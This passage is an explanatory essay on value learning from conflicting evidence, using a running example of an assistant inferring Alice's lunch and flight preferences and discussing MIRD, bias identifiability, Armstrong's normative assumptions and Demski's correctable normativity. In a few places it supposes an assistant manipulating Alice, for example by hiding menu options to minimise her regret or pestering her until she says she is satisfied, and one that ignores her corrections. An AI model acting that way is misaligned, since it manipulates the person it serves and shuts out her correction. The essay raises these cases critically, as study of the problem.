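The assistant concludes that Alice probably wants soup, which she has never mentioned or ordered. From either source alone, it would have given soup a probability of about 2%. If both models were right, this would be the correct conclusion from very unusual evidence. It is far more likely that one of the models is wrong, perhaps because it leaves out Alice's wish to impress her friends. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, every hypothesis then fits one of the sources badly, and rescaling the tiny products until they add up to one probably gives a meaningless result.

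The average of the three products, P(data), is about 0.0002. It would have been 0.27 if Alice had said toast and ordered toast. The low value is a warning sign, but Bayes' rule divides by P(data), so the final probabilities look equally reasonable in both cases.

Removing soup from the list doesn't help much. Toast and cake are then equally likely, but if the assistant raised its estimate of the chance that a toast lover would order cake all week from 0.0001 to 0.001, toast would become ten times as likely as cake. The answer depends on the smallest probabilities in the table, which nobody can estimate well.

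*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) found a similar problem in real data from Twitter. It estimated how likely a user was to value a notification, given what the user did with it. A model that treated clicks, replies and other actions as independent evidence produced negative probabilities for almost all of them, which the researchers had to round up to zero. A better model accounted for the fact that some actions must come before others, but a click still lowered the probability of value from 50% to 32%, because people often open a tweet before complaining about it. Once the model included this, a click raised the probability to 65% and a reply to 93%.

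Fixing the observation model is the best remedy when someone can find the fault in it. The researchers found this fault because they already expected a click to be a good sign. In the example of Alice's cake, though, people disagree about what a good model would look like.

### Mixing behaviour instead of multiplying probabilities

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose retreating to a wider range of possibilities when two sources conflict. They start with two reward functions, one learned from each source, and look for a distribution over reward functions that an agent can use while it is still learning. A household robot shouldn't have to find out how its owners want their walls painted before it bakes a cake. But it also shouldn't use up the last of the flour if they may want it for something else. The researchers set four requirements for the distribution:

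1. It should allow for separate errors about each feature, by including every reward function that takes each of its weights from one source or the other.
2. It should include trade-offs that lie between those of the two sources.
3. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, it should mostly lead to that behaviour too. If both would have a robot wash dishes with soap, the robot needn't ask about soap.
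4. It should lead to each source's preferred behaviour about equally often, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

The requirements conflict, because the more a learner trusts what its sources agree on, the less protection it has against a mistake they share. The researchers' algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), puts the third and fourth first:

1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
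2. Simulate a set of attempts at the task. In each attempt, an agent pursues the first source's reward function with probability b, and the second source's otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains the whole set, as if a single person had produced it.
4. Repeat with new values of b, and use the resulting collection of reward functions as the distribution.

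An agent that follows any reward function in the collection will, on average, behave like a mixture of the two original agents:

average behaviour = b × behaviour under source 1 + (1 − b) × behaviour under source 2

"Behaviour" here means how much of each feature the agent ends up with, such as the number of cakes. If both sources lead to the same number of cakes, so does every mixture. The researchers also prove that no mixture scores lower on the person's true reward function than the worse of the two sources. This is reassuring if at least one source is decent and the other isn't dangerous.

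MIRD doesn't meet the first two requirements, but a variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") meets both because it simulates agents with every combination of the two sources' weights. The tradeoff is that MIRD-IF meets only the weakest version of the third requirement.

The researchers compared these methods with five simpler ones in a toy kitchen. A robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast, and it can't reverse any of these steps. It chooses the action with the highest

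value − λ × average loss of future options

where the loss is how much the action reduces what the robot could still achieve under each reward function in the distribution, and λ sets how cautious it is.

In one set-up, the first source gave cake a reward of 3, the second gave toast a reward of 3, and both gave pasta a reward of 1. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because both 3s might be mistakes, in which case pasta would be best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept either result as correct, depending on which requirement matters more.

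In another case, both sources favoured cake, with rewards of 1 and about 0.1. The robot baked a cake under six of the seven methods. The seventh method treated the two rewards as noisy measurements and drew a bell curve around their average of 0.55. The curve was so wide that it implied about a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the robot didn't bake one.

In the last case, one source rewarded only toast, and the other gave a smaller reward only for cake. The robot ought to make dough and then stop. Adding the two reward functions always led to toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward determined the outcome least often, though the robot sometimes did nothing.

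These simulations cover one small kitchen and use mostly handwritten rewards. They show that the choice of method can matter as much as the evidence, since the same two sources led to dough or to untouched flour depending on the method. Which method would suit a real person whose words and choices conflict remains untested here.

### Booking a flight

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also describe an assistant that has to book Alice a flight. She has said that she wants the shortest one, which gives a weight of −1 for each dollar and −9 for each hour. In the past she has usually taken cheaper flights, which gives −9 for each dollar and −1 for each hour. The four available flights score as follows:

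| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her past choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

Her words favour the $9 flight, her past choices favour the $1 flight, and the average of the two favours the $2 flight. The $2 flight is a sensible compromise if her real trade-off lies between the two. But if she is travelling to see a sick relative and meant exactly what she said, taking it wastes four hours of her time.

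The compromise also depends on arbitrary numbers. The average picks the $1 flight if her words get less than 12.5% of the weight, the $2 flight from there to 59%, the $6 flight from 59% to 81%, and the $9 flight above that. Multiplying the weights from her words by ten would not change how those weights rank the flights, but it would make the simple average pick the $9 flight.

MIRD avoids that problem but has another. When b is one half, about half of the simulated trips use the $1 flight and half use the $9 flight. MIRD must then fit a single reward function to someone who takes both extremes and skips the middle. If that function has only one weight for cost and one for time, both weights must be positive, because the extreme flights have the highest totals of dollars plus hours. The assistant would reproduce the mixture of flights, but it would conclude that Alice enjoys both expense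 and delay, and would book a $20 flight that took 20 hours if one became available.

If the assistant keeps both reward functions open instead of averaging them, gives each a probability of one half and has to book now, it will still pick the $2 flight, because a flight's expected score is the average of its two scores. Uncertainty changes what the assistant does only if it can wait, reserve a seat or ask. Booking the $2 flight loses 29 points if her words are right and 5 if her past choices are, or 17 on average. A question that settled which reward function is right would therefore be worth up to 17 points, assuming a point means the same in both.

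For a flight, asking is the best of the three. The assistant can show Alice all four options, and she may realise that "the shortest" was a careless way to say she didn't want to spend nine hours in the air. But current agents rarely ask. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests AI agents that use mobile apps for particular users. On average, each task had 0.89 details that an agent could learn only by asking, but the agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the user-dependent decisions right. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's usual option was unavailable. A sold-out flight is therefore more likely to prompt a question than a less obvious uncertainty about what the user wants.

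An assistant also has to choose what to ask about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn from demonstrations in which the teacher attended to some features and neglected others. The method keeps what the robot learned about the attended features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features don't matter. The robot then asks the person to choose between two options that differ in the neglected features, and tells them which features to look at. In simulations with few questions, discarding the unreliable inferences improved on the standard approach by up to 30.8%, because the standard approach uses its early questions to correct mistakes.

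Alice's assistant could do the same by treating her trade-off between cost and time as unknown, instead of starting from the average and waiting for her to correct it. But if she often says one thing and books another, her answer to a hypothetical question is just one more statement. It is better to ask when she is about to pay, because her answer is then also a choice.

### Two channels with different biases

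In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin proposes using the disagreement between how people act and which actions they approve of as evidence. Martin assumes that the same preferences lie behind both, while some biases differ. For example, people are more impatient in what they do than in what they say they want. Under this assumption, any difference between the two must be bias, and a learner could subtract it.

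The difficulty is easy to see in algebra. Let v be how much more Alice values cake than toast, a the bias in her actions and b the bias in her approval:

action = v + a

approval = v + b

action − approval = a − b

The value v cancels out. The difference shows how far apart the two biases are, but says nothing about what either of them distorts. Suppose Alice acts as if cake were better by 2 points, and approves as if it were worse by 1. All of these explanations fit:

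| Assumption | v | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her approval is unbiased | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Her actions are unbiased | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| The biases are equal and opposite | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Both channels favour cake too much | −4 | 6 | 3 |

A third channel, such as how she feels in the evening, adds a third equation but also a third unknown bias. With any number of channels, the learner can add any amount to v, subtract the same amount from every bias, and fit the data just as well.

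Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves something similar about a single channel, the comparisons people make between two options. The model is

log-odds of choosing the first option = default tendency + attention × difference in value

Any set of values fits the equation when paired with the right default tendencies, so more comparisons of the same kind can't separate the three terms. If Alice picks each of two flights half the time, the flights may be equally good, or one may have a long stopover that she hasn't noticed.

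The two-channel proposal is still useful. If the same values lie behind action and approval, a gap between them proves that at least one is biased, so the assistant knows where to ask questions. Comparing situations also helps. If Alice eats more cake when it is on display but approves of it no more than usual, the display probably tempts her, though that is still an assumption. The assistant can't detect a bias that affects both channels equally. Martin accepts that a learner would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, and hopes only that it would need less. That seems right, but some explicit information will always be necessary.

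### Deciding which source prevails

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leads to the same conclusion for behaviour in general, so somebody has to supply a normative assumption. In practice, people who combine sources usually let one of them override the others when they conflict.

At Twitter, Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a tweet never values it, and used that assumption to infer how every other action relates to value. They call this signal an anchor, and acknowledge that the anchor and the structure of the model define "value". They considered using likes as a positive anchor, but people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. "See less often" is a better choice, though someone might click it on a tweet that was upsetting but important.

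When statements and behaviour conflict, economists usually trust behaviour. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain what people actually choose, and uses their statements only to discover hidden differences between people. Someone who reports a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it pays differs from someone who reports 90% only when the pay is high, even if both exaggerate. The paper applies this method to Americans approaching retirement, who had said how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good or poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual choices implied a smaller effect, and so did the combined method.

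This is a clever way to learn from statements without having to believe them, and the right rule for forecasting how many people will be at work. But a woman who said she would stop working if she fell ill, and then kept working because she needed the money, may have described her values accurately. Her statement could be better evidence than her behaviour for someone designing a disability pension.

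The right rule can also depend on what a system is for. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a student who keeps asking a chatbot for direct answers while trying to learn a subject. It leaves open which preferences should dominate.

Armstrong looks for rules that people already apply to each other. One, in *Normative assumptions*, is that stated regret is accurate. For example, a person might say "I'm happy with my gift" after receiving a sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after receiving an iPhone. If the words are treated only as behaviour, they don't show which gift the person prefers, because the person may just want to make one sound after a sword and another after an iPhone. If regret is accurate, the person prefers the sword. Even then, they may have tried to lie about this preference and failed. To rule that out, an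 observer would have to see whether they also try to get swords.

Armstrong argues that such an assumption helps define a person's reward function rather than helping us discover it. One reader objected that this assumes there are no independent facts about what people ought to value. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to a learner, which couldn't infer such facts from Alice's behaviour even if they existed.

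The regret rule usually works for Alice. If she regrets in the evening that she ate cake, the assistant should count the cake as a lapse. But people also express regret out of politeness, and some regret nearly everything they do. A system that relied on this rule alone might also try to minimise regret, perhaps by not telling Alice about the other options on the menu.

A second post with the same title adds emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. Armstrong compares three versions of an experiment on what people will pay. In the first, they hear an irrelevant number beforehand. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them. In the third, the seller does so while the whole world watches. Armstrong expects the price to shift in all three, but would call the first shift a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. This is because people see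 insults and reputation as part of their lives, and random numbers as irrelevant.

Under this rule, Alice values the Friday cake because it belongs to the story she tells about herself and her sister, while the slice she grabs at the counter on a Tuesday is a quirk because it belongs to no story. Most people would say the same. However, Armstrong admits that people's stories are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. If Alice came from a family that prided itself on never refusing dessert, the Tuesday slice would also belong to a story, and the rule would count it as something she values.

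### Asking people which answers to trust

Armstrong argues that letting people say which of their statements are reliable, or training a system on a database of known lies, is just asking people again. If Alice may be misleading about toast, she may be just as misleading when she says she was honest about it. If other people label her answers, their biases determine what counts as her bias.

Speech can't by itself settle what people value, because it is also behaviour. One could explain everything ever written by assuming that people always do exactly what they want and use words strategically, as a dishonest politician does. On that view, a psychology textbook that describes temptation shows only that somebody wanted to write it. A learner can use the textbook as information about temptation only if it first assumes that the author was mostly sincere.

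Wrong assumptions about sincerity can be hard to correct. Suppose the assistant believes that people mean what they say only when they are upset and in public. If Alice calmly tells it in private that this is wrong, it will ignore her because it assumes she doesn't mean it. If she shouts the correction in the café, it may listen, but it will also believe anything else she shouted that week, even if she didn't mean it.

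The opposite mistake is to assume that people's reports are always correct. An assistant that assumed this and had the job of making Alice say she was satisfied could pester her until she said it.

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough to teach a system roughly what a bias is, and it can then learn the rest by reading psychology papers and novels as their authors intended. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the system makes large errors wherever it has no labels. Language models have made the optimistic scenario more plausible since 2020, because they predict everyday moral judgments well. They can probably recognise that most people would call the Tuesday cake a temptation, but that doesn't settle whether it is one for Alice.

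In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people make similar assumptions about each other and a system only needs to extract them. A commenter replied that the methods people use to infer each other's preferences are just as unidentifiable as the preferences. That is true if a system has only observations of people's behaviour. It is less of a problem if people state the assumptions they make, though this again requires assuming that they are sincere.

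### Three policies for Alice's assistant

In ordinary life, what people choose, say, regret and conclude on reflection mostly agree. *Why we need a theory of human values* compares this to a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where a thermometer and a barometer seem to measure the same thing. In more varied weather, their readings would no longer rise and fall together. Armstrong expects AI to take people into unfamiliar situations, sometimes for good reasons such as ending poverty, where these sources would conflict and there would be no neutral way to choose between them.

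One policy is to let deliberation decide. The assistant follows what Alice concluded on her quiet evening, which was toast on weekdays and cake with her sister on Fridays. This rules out the Tuesday slice and allows the Friday one. Evidence that reflection removes some random errors gives the policy some support. But following Huckleberry Finn's deliberation would have sent his friend Jim back to slavery. The policy also gives no answer about the flight, which Alice didn't think about that evening.

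Defenders of this policy say that wiser versions of ourselves could also solve the problems with it. Armstrong is only partly persuaded, because people in an idealised setting might give in to social pressure, or might notice a danger only after they had changed themselves. Armstrong would settle questions about values early, while people still understand the pressures on them, and leave technical problems for later. The objection is that nobody has shown why people now would settle such questions better than people who have thought for longer. The dispute matters less for Alice's lunch, since she can reflect again next month, than for decisions that nobody can reverse.

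Another policy is to combine several methods that fail in different ways, much as the average guess of many amateurs can beat one expert's. On Tuesday, the receipts point to cake, while Alice's remark, her regret and her considered judgment all point to toast, so toast wins by three to one. But all three may come from her friends' opinions about food, in which case they will fail together. The result also depends on which methods the assistant chooses. If it added how long she looks at the cake and how much she would pay for it, cake might tie with toast.

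A stricter version would act only when a large majority of methods agree. It would order toast on Tuesday but never book the flight, because the two sources are evenly split on the flight. Armstrong objects to the whole approach because nobody can say which methods have failed without some idea of what they are supposed to measure. Still, a learner can benefit from varied methods without a complete theory, as long as it has reason to think their errors are unrelated.

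Abram Demski (2020), in *Normativity*, suggests treating no source as final. What people say, what they do and what they would conclude after long thought are all stand-ins for their values, and people can point out flaws in each. The system should accept corrections about particular decisions, about how it learns from decisions, and about how it handles corrections. Alice might give it one of each:

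- "Not cake today."
- "Ignore what I order when I've skipped breakfast."
- "Don't change the rules because of something I say when I'm hungry."

The assistant should generalise from these cases. If hunger makes her corrections unreliable, tiredness might too, and the assistant could check whether it does. Demski thinks people could stop teaching such a system once its remaining doubts about how to reason were close enough to their own.

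One reader saw a tension in this, because a system that can revise anything has nothing to keep it rational. Demski replies by comparing it to a computer, whose hardware stays fixed while it runs almost any program. This is reasonable, but the fixed part of the system still contains some assumptions, and so does each repair. As Armstrong notes in *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, programmers who fix a "bug" in a value-learning system are often adding their own preferences to it. For example, if the assistant keeps ordering cake for Alice, an engineer who dislikes sugar might report this as a fault, and her lunches could change without her ever knowing why.

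Demski's policy is the most attractive of the three for an assistant that talks to Alice every day, because it lets her correct whatever the other two get wrong. But Demski describes an aim rather than a working system, and the assistant has to order something while it learns. It could start with her considered judgment, use the other sources to look for possible mistakes in it, and ask before doing anything expensive or permanent.

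The hardest moment comes at noon on Tuesday, when Alice tells the assistant to forget what she said about hunger and order the cake. Under her earlier rule, it should ignore her, but she may have changed her mind. The assistant could order the cake, since one slice does little harm, and ask her that evening whether it should have refused. If she says yes but is furious the next time it refuses, it will have two sincere corrections that contradict each other, and she will have to decide which one it should follow.
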